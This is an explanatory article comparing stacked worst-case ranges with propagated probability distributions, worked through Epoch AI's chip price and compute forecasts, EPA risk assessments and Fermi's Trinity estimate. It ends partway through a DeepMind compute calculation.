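# From worst-case and best-case ranges to probability distributions in AI forecasts

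## Two ways to state the uncertainty of a multi-factor estimate

A multi-factor estimate combines several uncertain inputs, usually by multiplying, dividing or adding them. Much of what outsiders know about the scale of artificial intelligence comes from such estimates, because companies seldom publish the figures. For example, an analyst may estimate the number of AI chips by dividing revenue by price, and the cost of training a model by multiplying chip-hours by an hourly rate.

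Every input is uncertain, so the result is too, and analysts express this uncertainty in two main ways. Some calculate the result twice, first with every input at the end of its range that lowers the result and then with every input at the end that raises it, and report the two answers as a stacked range. Others give each input a probability distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible value, and use these to calculate the distribution of the result, called the propagated distribution.

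### A chip price from two inputs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, counts many AI chips by dividing revenue by price. One of its price estimates concerns the B200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Epoch AI put the cost of making a B200 at $5,700 to $7,300, and Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs, at 75% to 80%. Production takes up the rest of the price, so

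price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The stacked range needs only two divisions:

- Low end: $5,700 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = $22,800
- High end: $7,300 ÷ (1 − 0.80) = $36,500

Epoch AI gives this range, and it is a good example of the arithmetic, though Epoch AI adds that the method is arguably less credible than working from financial reports because the margin on this chip is unknown.

The other calculation depends on what the input ranges mean. The 95th percentile of a quantity is the value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. The 50th percentile is the median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th and should contain the true value nine times in ten. Epoch AI calls the cost range a confidence interval but gives no percentage for it, so this calculation assumes that both ranges are 90% intervals. It also assumes that the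 cost and the margin are independent, meaning that learning the true cost would not change anyone's view of the margin.

The lognormal distribution is a common choice for a positive quantity that enters an estimate by multiplication or division. In this distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition and division into subtraction, which makes the factors easier to combine. The width of a lognormal is its log spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645, where both values are those of the original quantity.

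1. Find the medians. For a lognormal, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives √(5,700 × 7,300) ≈ $6,451 for the cost and √(0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 0.2236 for 1 − margin. The median price is 6,451 ÷ 0.2236, or about $28,850.
2. Find the log spreads. For the cost, ln(7,300 ÷ 6,451) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.0752. For 1 − margin, ln(0.25 ÷ 0.2236) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.0678.
3. Combine them. The squares of independent spreads add, so the log spread of the price is √(0.0752² + 0.0678²) ≈ 0.1013.
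4. Return to dollars. The 95th percentile lies above the median by a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.1013) ≈ 1.181, and the 5th percentile lies below it by the same factor.

| Method | Low end | Median | High end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked range | $22,800 | none | $36,500 | 1.60 |
| Propagated 90% interval | $24,400 | $28,850 | $34,100 | 1.40 |

Both rows start from the same four numbers, but the propagated interval is about 30% narrower in dollars because extremes seldom coincide. The cost has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding $7,300, and the margin has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 80%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 400. The stacked range would be the correct 90% interval only if cost and margin were perfectly correlated, so that a high cost always came with an equally high margin.

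Most real estimates have more than two inputs or less convenient distributions, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might pair a cost of $6,900 with a margin of 76%, which gives a price of $28,750. The next might pair $6,000 with 79%, which gives about $28,570. In both draws, one input raises the price while the other lowers it, and most draws involve some cancelling of this kind. After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the prices, and the 500th and 9,500th approximate the ends of the 90% interval.

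The average of all the draws approximates the mean. In the B200 case, it is about $29,000, slightly above the median, because a lognormal distribution extends further above its median than below it. The choice of distribution makes little difference here either. If the input ranges were hard limits and every value between them were equally likely, the 90% interval for the price would be about $24,600 to $33,900.

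The production cost comes from a simulation. Epoch AI drew at random the share of chips that survive manufacture (40% to 70%), the price of memory ($14 to $17 per gigabyte), the share of finished packages that work (65% to 95%) and several other inputs, then added up the components. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, the loss from failed packages could be between $420 and $1,700. That range is nearly $1,300 wide, yet the range for the whole chip is only $1,600 wide. The B200 price estimate therefore combines the two methods, using a simulation for the cost and then a stack for the price.

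Elsewhere in the same documentation, Epoch AI combined two ranges without multiplying their ends. The GB200 is the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells in server racks, and the GB300 is its successor. Epoch AI took a GB200 price of $33,000 to $42,000, applied a premium of 10% to 20%, assumed no correlation between the two, and arrived at $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. The four-step calculation above reproduces those figures. Multiplying the ends would have given $36,300 to $50,400. The two methods nearly agree here because the premium adds much less uncertainty than the price, which leaves little error to cancel.

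### One unknown number or many different ones

A price range may describe a single price that nobody knows exactly, or prices that differ from buyer to buyer. Risk analysts call the first uncertainty and the second variability. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) defines uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about particular factors or models, and variability as true differences within a population. More research can reduce uncertainty, but it usually can only improve the description of variability.

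Chip prices involve both variability and uncertainty. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a GB200 rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the kind of buyer, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. That spread is variability. Uncertainty is doubt about the average price over all buyers, which is a single number within the range. Anyone who estimates the number of chips by dividing Nvidia's revenue by a price needs that average. Treating the whole spread as doubt about the average would overstate the doubt about the chip count. The spread is needed when estimating what one particular company paid.

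Nvidia's chief executive removed much of the uncertainty about the price of Hopper chips, the generation before the B200, by disclosing that 4 million of them had brought in $100 billion of revenue outside China, an average of $25,000 each. Buyers still paid different prices. The average also remained somewhat uncertain, because both figures look rounded and Epoch AI's own division of Nvidia's revenue suggested an average closer to $30,000.

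A simulation does not separate uncertainty from variability unless the analyst builds it to. *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, guidance from an EPA regional office, warned that the software of the time could mislead because it treated uncertainty as if it were variability. Its example of variability was body weight, which differs between people in well-described ways, and its example of uncertainty was the frequency of trespassing on a polluted site, which is unknown.

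### Where the two habits come from

Rough ranges are respected in science largely because of the physicist Enrico Fermi. At the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed, saw them move about two and a half metres, and estimated the yield at 10 kilotons. He left no account of his reasoning, but *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs it as a multi-factor estimate. The movement of the paper and the thickness of the blast wave give the speed of the air, which implies that the wave carried about 1.5 kilotons of energy. According to theory available at Los Alamos, the wave still held about 0.15 of the bomb's energy when it reached Fermi, and dividing 1.5 by 0.15 gives 10 kilotons.

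The modern figure is 25 ± 2 kilotons, so Fermi's estimate was low by a factor of two and a half, a good result for a method that relied on scraps of paper. The error could have been larger. Katz notes that a numerical calculation from that time implied a share of about 0.016, which would have given a yield near 90 kilotons. Uncertainty about this one input could therefore change the estimate by a factor of nine.

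Teachers also teach the method with everyday examples. The mathematics magazine Plus estimates the number of piano tuners in Chicago by dividing a guessed 33,750 tunings a year by 1,000 tunings per tuner. It gets about 34 and concludes that the true number is probably between 10 and 100. This range is a judgement about the final answer rather than a result calculated from ranges for the inputs, and it has no stated probability.

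US agencies that regulated pollution and other health hazards made a practice of stacking "conservative" inputs, meaning inputs that give high estimates of risk. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how this worked for cancer risks at EPA. Analysts often assumed that plants ran at full capacity. For the "maximum individual risk", they assumed a person who spends their whole life at the point of highest pollution, never leaving even for school or work. Each assumption looked prudent by itself, but the overestimates multiplied. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection was that the exaggeration varied between hazards, so regulators could spend their effort on the wrong ones.

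The agency had chosen this policy deliberately. Its regional guidance described the estimates as "protective, rather than best" and gave the exposed public the benefit of the doubt. Adam Finkel, of the Center for Risk Management, also cautioned against hasty changes and wanted to preserve prudence along with good science. How far a cautious estimate overshoots varies widely, and it can't be determined from the estimate alone. EPA reported that at one contaminated site the single cautious figure fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a simulation with 5,000 draws, about where the agency wanted it. *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter 1998) cites a New Jersey case in which upper-end values for three exposure factors gave a cancer risk from chloroform of 8.3 in a million, compared with 0.95 in a million at the 95th percentile of a simulation.

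The simulations that exposed these differences were developed at the same laboratory as Fermi's bomb estimate. In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, Metropolis (1987) credits the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam with realizing that electronic computers could revive random sampling, after a review of early computer results in 1946. John von Neumann devised a way to track neutrons through a bomb core. Metropolis suggested the name as a reference to Ulam's uncle, who borrowed money from relatives because he "just had to go to Monte Carlo". Fermi had privately used the same technique in Rome about fifteen years earlier, with a small adding machine.

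Regulators took half a century to accept such techniques. EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) accepted them as "viable statistical tools", given adequate data and credible assumptions. It set eight conditions, including that analysts document their methods well enough for others to reproduce the results, justify the distributions they chose, account for correlations between inputs, and report the old single-figure calculation alongside where possible. It recommended starting with simple calculations and moving to complex ones only as the decision required. For human health, it left out the step from dose to disease until further study.

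### What an honest distribution has to achieve

Documentation and reproducible code let readers inspect a distribution, but its probabilities can still be wrong. The distribution should also be calibrated, meaning that across many estimates, the 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time and the 50% intervals contain it half the time. An analyst whose 90% intervals always contain the true value is also badly calibrated, because narrower intervals could have contained it 90% of the time and been more informative.

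A single miss therefore proves little, and a range without a percentage is hard to score. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gave a "plausible range" of 2 to 3 million for the number of Trainium2 chips, Amazon's own AI processor, in use at the end of 2025. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million, well below that range. But "plausible" might have meant a 90% chance of containing the true number or a two-in-three chance, and the miss would be surprising only if it meant 90%.

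The confidence level assigned to the input ranges can matter more than the choice between stacking and propagating them. If the two B200 ranges were 50% intervals, the same lognormal calculation would give a 90% interval of about $19,200 to $43,300 for the price, which extends beyond the stacked range at both ends. Epoch AI faced a similar problem with the GB200. Its evidence pointed to $35,000 to $40,000, which it thought reasonable as a middle-50% interval, and it widened this to $33,000 to $42,000 with an adjustment it called "somewhat unprincipled". A lognormal with its middle 50% between $35,000 and $40,000 has a 90% interval of about $31,800 to $44,000. Propagating inputs that are too narrow gives a result that is too narrow. A stacked range built from the same inputs may then contain the truth more often, but only because the extra width from stacking happens to offset the narrowness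 of the inputs.

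## How improbable a stack of worst cases is

The stacked range for the B200 price was only moderately wider than the 90% interval because it combined just two inputs. With more inputs, the ends of a stack quickly become very improbable. For a product of independent lognormal inputs, a short formula gives the percentile of each end.

### The percentile of a stacked product

The formula uses normal scores. A normal score, z, is the number of standard deviations between the median of a bell curve and a given percentile. It is 0 for the 50th percentile, 1.282 for the 90th and 1.645 for the 95th. The function Φ turns a score back into a percentile, so Φ(1.645) = 0.95.

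Suppose an analyst multiplies several independent lognormal inputs, whose logarithms have standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and sets each input at the percentile with z-score z.

1. The logarithm of each input lies zσᵢ above the logarithm of its median.
2. These logarithms add, so the logarithm of the stacked result lies z × Σσᵢ above that of the median result, where Σσᵢ is the sum of the spreads.
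3. The log spread of the true product is only √Σσᵢ², as in the B200 calculation.
4. Dividing the distance in step 2 by the spread in step 3 gives the score of the stacked result, and Φ converts it to a percentile:

percentile = Φ(z × Σσᵢ ÷ √Σσᵢ²)

If all n inputs have the same spread, this simplifies to Φ(z√n).

| Every input set at its | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
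| 75th percentile | 83rd | 88th | 93rd | 98th |
| 90th percentile | 96.5th | 98.7th | 99.8th | 99.997th |
| 95th percentile | 99.0th | 99.8th | 99.99th | 99.99999th |

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, analysed the same lognormal case and found that the gap between the inputs' percentile and the result's depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. There is no gap at the median, where z is zero, so multiplying the inputs' medians gives the median of the product.

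The true value is as unlikely to fall below the stacked low end as above the stacked high end. Stacking the 90% intervals of five equally uncertain inputs gives a range that contains the true value about 99.98% of the time. For the B200 price, the formula puts the stacked high end of $36,500 at the 99th percentile, so the stacked range would contain the true price 98% of the time.

With three inputs, the chance that all of them exceed their 95th percentiles is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that their product exceeds the stacked value is higher, about 1 in 460. The product can exceed it when one input is extraordinarily high and the others are only fairly high.

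The effect on width is just as large. If five inputs each have a 90% interval from a third of the median to three times the median, the stacked range extends 3⁵, or 243, times above and below the median result. The propagated 90% interval extends only 3^√5, or about 12, times either way. The top of the stacked range is therefore about 59,000 times the bottom, compared with about 136 times for the propagated interval. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations* (Grilo, 2024) recommends shortcuts of this kind for Fermi estimates, using the ratio between two percentiles of each input.

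The formula can also be used in reverse. To reach the 95th percentile of a product of five equally uncertain inputs, an analyst would set each input at a z-score of 1.645 ÷ √5, or roughly its 77th percentile. With three inputs, the figure is roughly the 83rd percentile.

These numbers assume that the inputs are independent and lognormal. Positive correlation between inputs makes a stack less improbable. A product of lognormals is exactly lognormal, and Vose Software's *The Central Limit Theorem (CLT)* explains why a product of many independent inputs of other shapes also tends towards a lognormal. That approximation is weakest in the tails, and EPA's regional guidance warned that the tails of simulated risks are very sensitive to the shapes of the inputs. A value at the "99.99th percentile" is therefore very improbable, but the odds of exceeding it could easily be several times higher or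 lower than 1 in 10,000.

### How far a stack overshoots

A very improbable value may still be close to a reasonable one. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore used two measures. One is the percentile that the stacked value occupies in the simulated distribution. The other is a ratio, F. If every input is at its 95th percentile, F is the stacked result divided by the 95th percentile of the simulated result. For independent lognormals,

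F = e^(z × (Σσᵢ − √Σσᵢ²))

The stacked high end of the B200 price exceeds the propagated high end by only 7%, so F is 1.07. If two inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three, their stacked high end would also fall at the 99th percentile, but F would be 1.9. With five such inputs, F would be about 21. A buyer could tolerate a 7% overshoot, but an overshoot by a factor of 21 would make a budget useless.

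Cullen also applied the measures to five published simulations with more complicated structures. The caution compounded greatly in some and much less in others. The number of inputs alone does not predict how much it will compound.

### Unequal spreads, denominators and sums

Much of the difference comes from unequal uncertainty. EPA's *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004), a staff paper that answered critics of the agency's caution, describes an exposure calculated from several factors. The concentration of a chemical varies by three orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of 1,000, while the other factors vary by about 25% either way. The paper gives no percentiles for the example, but the formula can supply them if there are three of these minor factors and all the ranges are 90% intervals:

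| Concentration | Three minor factors | Percentile of the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 95th percentile | 97th |
| 95th percentile | median | 95th |
| median | 95th percentile | 62nd |

Stacking the worst cases of four equally uncertain inputs would have given the 99.95th percentile. When one input dominates, the true distribution of the result is nearly as wide as the distribution of that input, so stacking the others adds little. The same table shows that an estimate can contain three "worst-case" inputs and still be close to the middle of the distribution if the analyst used a typical value for the dominant input.

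An input in a denominator must be set at its low end to raise the result, as 1 − margin was in the B200 price. The formula still holds when every input is set at the end that raises the result, because dividing by a lognormal quantity leaves its log spread unchanged. If every input is set at its numerically high end instead, a cost of $7,300 is divided by 0.25 to give $29,200, which is close to the median of $28,850 because the two extremes cancel.

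Stacking worst cases can produce an impossible result when the same quantity appears twice in a calculation. Suppose a company sold 2 to 4 million chips and its rivals sold 4 to 8 million. The company's highest possible market share is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 50%. An analyst who divides the company's highest sales by the lowest total for the market, 6 million, gets 67%. That share is impossible because the calculation uses 4 million for the company's sales in the numerator and 2 million in the denominator.

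The percentile formula also holds for sums of independent, normally distributed items, with the spreads now ordinary standard deviations in dollars or chips. Setting five equal items to their 95th percentiles again puts the total at the 99.99th percentile, but the overshoot is much smaller than in a product. If each item's 95th percentile is 1.5 times its median, the stacked total is 1.5 times the median total, regardless of the number of items. The 95th percentile of a five-item total is about 1.22 times the median, so F is 1.23. For a product of five factors with the same relative uncertainty, the stack is 7.6 times the median and the 95th percentile is 2.5 times the median, so F is about 3.1.

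This explains a finding by Cogliano (1997), cited by EPA's staff, about adding upper-bound cancer risks from several chemicals. As the number of chemicals grew, the sum became increasingly improbable as an estimate of the total risk. Yet it probably stayed within a factor of two or three of a properly calculated upper bound, so F remained tolerable.

Simulating one item and multiplying the result by the number of items can greatly overstate the chance of an extreme total. Vose Software's *Aggregate distributions introduction* describes this common mistake with an analyst who simulates one customer's purchase and multiplies it by 1,000. A single purchase, with a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $35, has an 8.6% chance of exceeding $50, so the faulty model gives the same chance that 1,000 customers together spend more than $50,000. If the customers are independent, the total has a mean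 of $20,000 and a standard deviation of about $1,100, so $50,000 is 27 standard deviations above the mean. A Monte Carlo simulation can contain this error if it uses one draw for all 1,000 customers instead of a separate draw for each.

### The dispute over Superfund sites

The formula applies when every input is set at the same high percentile, but regulators seldom do this. Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land, led to a dispute over how large the overshoot is in practice. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, described EPA's goal as a cancer risk that no more than 5 to 10% of the exposed population would exceed after cleanup, which corresponds to the 90th to 95th percentile. They argued that EPA's own guidance compounded cautious inputs and so required far more protection than the agency had decided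 on.

Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*, examined 141 sites and found that EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as mean inputs did. Multiplying three inputs, each set at three times its mean, would have the same effect. The figure is not comparable with Cullen's F because it measures the distance from a mean-based estimate, and an agency that aims for the 95th percentile intends to be above the mean. It therefore doesn't show how much of that gap was unintended, though it does show how much money and effort could depend on the choice of inputs.

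*Use of Monte Carlo simulation for human exposure assessment at a Superfund site* (Smith, 1994) reports a more direct test at a site in the northeastern United States. Industrial solvents had reached household wells, and residents swallowed them in tap water and inhaled them in the shower. EPA's standard calculation gave a lifetime cancer risk of 1.14 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 880, which was between the 95th and 99th percentiles of 5,000 simulated risks. The corresponding estimate for illnesses other than cancer was between the 90th and 95th percentiles, within the goal that Burmaster and Harris described. Smith judged the standard method "reasonably protective" in this case.

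Two equally uncertain inputs at their 95th percentiles would already have reached the 99th percentile, so the cancer estimate was only about as extreme as a mild stack of worst cases. The choice of concentration may explain this. EPA's staff noted that Superfund calculations use a cautious estimate of the average concentration instead of a high percentile of the individual measurements. Concentration usually varies more than the other inputs, so this choice makes the result less extreme. The well simulation varied people's exposure but held the chemicals' potency fixed. If the potency figures were set high, the standard estimate was more cautious than its percentile suggests.

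In their paper, EPA's staff disputed critics who had implied that combining two inputs set at their 95th percentiles gives a result above the 99th percentile, and that combining three gives one above the 99.9th. The staff accepted this reasoning when all the inputs vary equally, but said such cases are rare. Even for identical lognormal distributions, the critics' figures are slightly too high, since the formula gives the 99.0th and 99.8th percentiles. The staff were right that the effect is weaker when some inputs vary more than others. They also conceded that without a detailed uncertainty analysis, nobody can tell where an estimate lies in the range of plausible outcomes. This supports the critics' more important complaint that a decision-maker who receives only the cautious figure does not know how cautious it is.

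Defenders of caution also replied that very wide distributions can have means as high as their 95th percentiles, because rare large values pull the mean upwards. The National Academies staff paper *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994) makes this argument with an example of 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 and the mean is 19.47 (misprinted in the paper as 1.947). Multiplying the 95th percentiles of distributions like this gives a result below the mean, so the stack is not cautious for someone who cares about the average outcome.

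The reply is correct, but it applies only when each input is extremely uncertain. For a lognormal, the mean reaches the 95th percentile only when σ is about 3.3, which means a 90% interval spanning a factor of roughly 50,000. Estimates of chip prices and production costs are far narrower. The same National Academies text also defends caution with the example of a traveller who allows extra time to reach an airport because being late is worse than being early. That is a good reason to plan for a high percentile of the total journey time, but not to add up the worst time for every stage without checking which percentile the total represents.

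### Forecasts of models above 10²⁶ operations

Scenario forecasts can also stack worst cases without visibly multiplying ranges. Some AI rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶. Regulators therefore want to know how many models will exceed such thresholds.

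Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important. It uses six inputs and changes three of them together to form its scenarios:

| By 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
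| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models per year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Every input in the conservative column lowers the count, and every input in the aggressive column raises it. Epoch AI also draws a shaded 80% interval around each scenario, but these intervals cover only the other three inputs: hardware performance per dollar, the length of training runs, and the historical division of compute among models. The shading around the median line therefore leaves out the uncertainty about investment and the number of models, which is the reason for having scenarios.

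Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios "plausible extremes" and gives no probability that the count will fall between them. Its method provides a clue. It asked 13 staff members for 10th and 90th percentiles for two of the three scenario inputs, and chose trajectories that roughly matched the average answers. If all the scenario values are 10th and 90th percentiles, the formula gives a rough idea of the probability between 61 and 528:

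- About 97%, if the three inputs are independent and matter equally.
- About 93%, if only two of them matter much. This may be closer to the truth, because Epoch AI found that the number of models near the frontier has little influence on the count by 2030.
- 80%, if the three inputs always rise and fall together.

These percentages are only approximate because the count is not a simple product of the inputs. They also ignore the three inputs in the shaded intervals, and including those would put more of the probability outside the scenarios. Epoch AI found that using the historical pattern of compute from a different year could alone change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two.

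A boom could easily raise all three scenario inputs at once. If investors expected large profits from AI, they would pay for larger clusters, more companies would enter, and more of them could afford to train models near the frontier. The aggressive scenario describes this kind of boom. Because its inputs would tend to rise together, it is more probable than a calculation that assumes independence would imply.

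The scenario's physical requirements make it less likely. Epoch AI estimated that training all the models in the scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, but it expected total AI power capacity to be around 100 gigawatts. An earlier version had assumed a $2 trillion cluster. Epoch AI halved that figure after this check but still called the required power supply "plausible but unlikely".

The conservative scenario is closer to a pure stack of worst cases. It combines low investment with a strong concentration of compute in the largest runs. Epoch AI chose this combination because it gives the lowest counts, and acknowledges in a note that it "isn't necessarily likely". The two assumptions might even conflict, because if spending on the largest cluster stopped growing, rivals would have time to catch up and the number of models near the frontier could rise.

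Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made a similar forecast by simulation a month earlier. They ran their model 1,000 times with random values for the growth of compute, the share of compute used by the largest model, and the division of the rest between large and small models. For the end of 2028, they forecast a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Both forecasts cover the end of 2026, which allows a direct comparison:

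| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 | Low | Median | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scenarios | 10 | 30 | 80 | 8 |
| Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 12 | 24 | 38 | 3.2 |

The medians are close, but the scenarios span a much wider range than Kumar and Manning's interval. Part of the difference comes from stacking, and part arises because their interval is probably too narrow. They combined two estimates of annual growth in AI compute, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, into a weighted average of 4.1, then added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The higher estimate is more than four standard deviations above that average, so the simulation gives almost no probability to a growth rate that one of its two sources supports.

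The weights also have a large effect. Kumar and Manning gave the higher rate a quarter of the weight and described this choice as subjective. With a tenth of the weight, the median for 2028 falls from 81 to 64, and with half it rises to 101. Their interval also doesn't account for the bias from using a database of only notable models, which tends to make the counts too low. Drawing the 3.4-fold rate in three-quarters of the runs and the 6.3-fold rate in the rest would better express the disagreement about growth.

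In April 2025, Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models above 10²⁶ FLOP at two. If the number at the end of 2026 is between 39 and 80, it will be above their 90% interval but within Epoch AI's scenarios. Scoring the forecasts will require some care because Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions developed from it as one model. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies have been publishing less about how they train their systems, so some models near 10²⁶ FLOP will have only estimated compute.

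### How to detect stacking in a report

A reader can usually identify a stack from the published ranges with a calculator.

1. Write down which end of each input the low and high results use. If every input favours the same direction, the result is a stack, even if the report calls it a pair of scenarios.
2. For each input, calculate L = ln(high ÷ low), then do the same for the reported result. In products and quotients, a stacked result has an L equal to the sum of the inputs' Ls. Independent propagation gives approximately the square root of the sum of their squares. A value in between suggests that the analyst allowed for correlation. For sums, use high minus low in place of L.
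3. Find out which percentiles the input ranges represent. Multiply their normal score by ΣL ÷ √ΣL² and apply Φ to find the percentile of the stacked end. If the report gives no percentiles, try 80% and 90% intervals and see how much the answer changes.
4. Look for a common cause that could move several inputs together, and for a physical limit, such as electricity, that the combined extreme would break.
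5. Check which inputs any shaded interval covers. The interval may leave out the most uncertain ones.

Orders of magnitude are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the underlying quantities. If better hardware contributes 2 to 4 orders of magnitude and better algorithms contribute 1 to 3, adding the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 3 to 7. If both ranges are independent 90% intervals, the combined 90% interval is about 3.6 to 6.4. That interval spans a factor of about 670, compared with 10,000 for the stacked range.

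Two of Epoch AI's chip prices, one stacked and one not, show how well the second step works. For the stacked B200 price, L is 0.247 for the cost and 0.223 for 1 − margin. Their sum is 0.47, which matches the L of the published range, while the root of the sum of their squares is 0.33. For the GB300 price, which is not stacked, L is 0.241 for the GB200 price and 0.087 for the premium. Their sum is 0.33, and the root of the sum of their squares is 0.26, close to the published range's L of 0.25.

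## From ranges to a distribution: estimating one developer's AI chips

Replacing a stacked range with a propagated distribution takes little new evidence, but the analyst has to state several things that a stack leaves vague. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the quantity, its unit and its date.
2. Write the formula that produces it.
3. Say what each input's range means, including how likely it is to contain the true value.
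4. Choose a distribution for each input.
5. Draw a value for every input, calculate the result, and repeat thousands of times.
6. Read off the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
7. Find out which input contributes most to the width of the result.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the inputs, distributions and results of such calculations for five AI developers. Google DeepMind is a good example because it uses chips that its parent company, Google, owns and also needs for other purposes.

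### The quantity and the formula

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity available to DeepMind on 31 December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). It measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated 8-bit operations per second. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e.

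Under this definition, idle chips count because they are available, but chips that Google rents to other companies or uses to choose advertisements don't. The line between research and advertising is blurred, since some of DeepMind's research may support Google's advertising business. Epoch AI left this question open and judged that its uncertainty about how Google divides its chips was large enough to cover any overlap.

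The formula has three factors:

DeepMind's compute = owned fleet × operational share × DeepMind's share

The owned fleet consists of Nvidia chips and TPUs, which are Google's own AI processors. The operational share is the part of the fleet that Google has already installed and switched on. DeepMind's share needs a formula of its own, because Google divides its AI computing between Google Cloud, which serves business customers, and internal uses, and DeepMind's models run in both:

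DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's part of internal use

### What the ranges mean

Every range in the model is a 90% interval, but the evidence behind them varies greatly in quality.

| Input | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned (H100e) | 1.23M | 0.95M–1.58M | Epoch AI's estimates of chip purchases |
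| TPUs owned (H100e) | 3.73M | 3.07M–4.55M | Epoch AI's estimates of chip purchases |
| Operational share | 0.69 | 0.55–0.88 | Assumed delay between sale and use |
| Cloud share | 50% | 45%–55% | Statement by Alphabet's finance chief |
| DeepMind's part of cloud | 35% | 20%–61% | Comparison with other developers |
| DeepMind's part of internal use | 57% | 40%–81% | Research spending and analysts' estimates |

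The estimate of the cloud share is narrow because the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the share at "around half". The operational share follows from an assumed delay of half a quarter to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use. This delay matters a great deal because Google's fleet grew quickly, about 3.7-fold during 2025 by Epoch AI's medians. At a steady rate of growth, the fleet would have been 72% of its year-end size one quarter earlier and 52% two quarters earlier.

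Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's share of Google's cloud chips by comparing Google with its rivals. The cloud half of Google's chips was perhaps 1.6 to 2 million H100e. Anthropic and OpenAI sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. Epoch AI therefore put DeepMind's share of the cloud chips at "probably under 0.5". A lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 20% to 60% gives an 86% probability that the share is under 0.5, and a critic can dispute that number more easily than the word "probably".

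The weakest evidence concerns internal use. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion on research and development. Epoch AI took this as mild evidence that DeepMind's research alone used around 1 million H100e, roughly half of Google's internal capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took more, about 40% of all Google's computing. Since training falls outside Google Cloud, that would be 80% of the internal half before counting any consumer product, almost at the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI calls the estimate "significant guesswork", and some statisticians would refuse to put a single distribution on such weak evidence.

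### Stacking, simulating and calculating by hand

To stack the inputs downwards, an analyst would calculate

(0.949M + 3.07M) × 0.55 × (0.55 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.40) ≈ 0.64M H100e

The cloud share is set to its high value here because DeepMind accounts for a smaller share of cloud use than of internal use. Setting each input to its opposite end gives about 3.9 million, six times as much. Stacking the three main factors instead gives a narrower range of 0.75 to 3.45 million. The width of the range therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the estimate, even when the underlying knowledge is the same.

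A simulation draws all six inputs together. One draw might have 1.31 million H100e of Nvidia chips, 3.60 million of TPUs, an operational share of 0.75 and a cloud share of 51%, with DeepMind using 28% of cloud and 62% of internal capacity. DeepMind's share is then 0.51 × 0.28 + 0.49 × 0.62, or 44.7%, and the result is 1.64 million H100e. The cloud share appears twice in the formula, and the same drawn value must be used both times.

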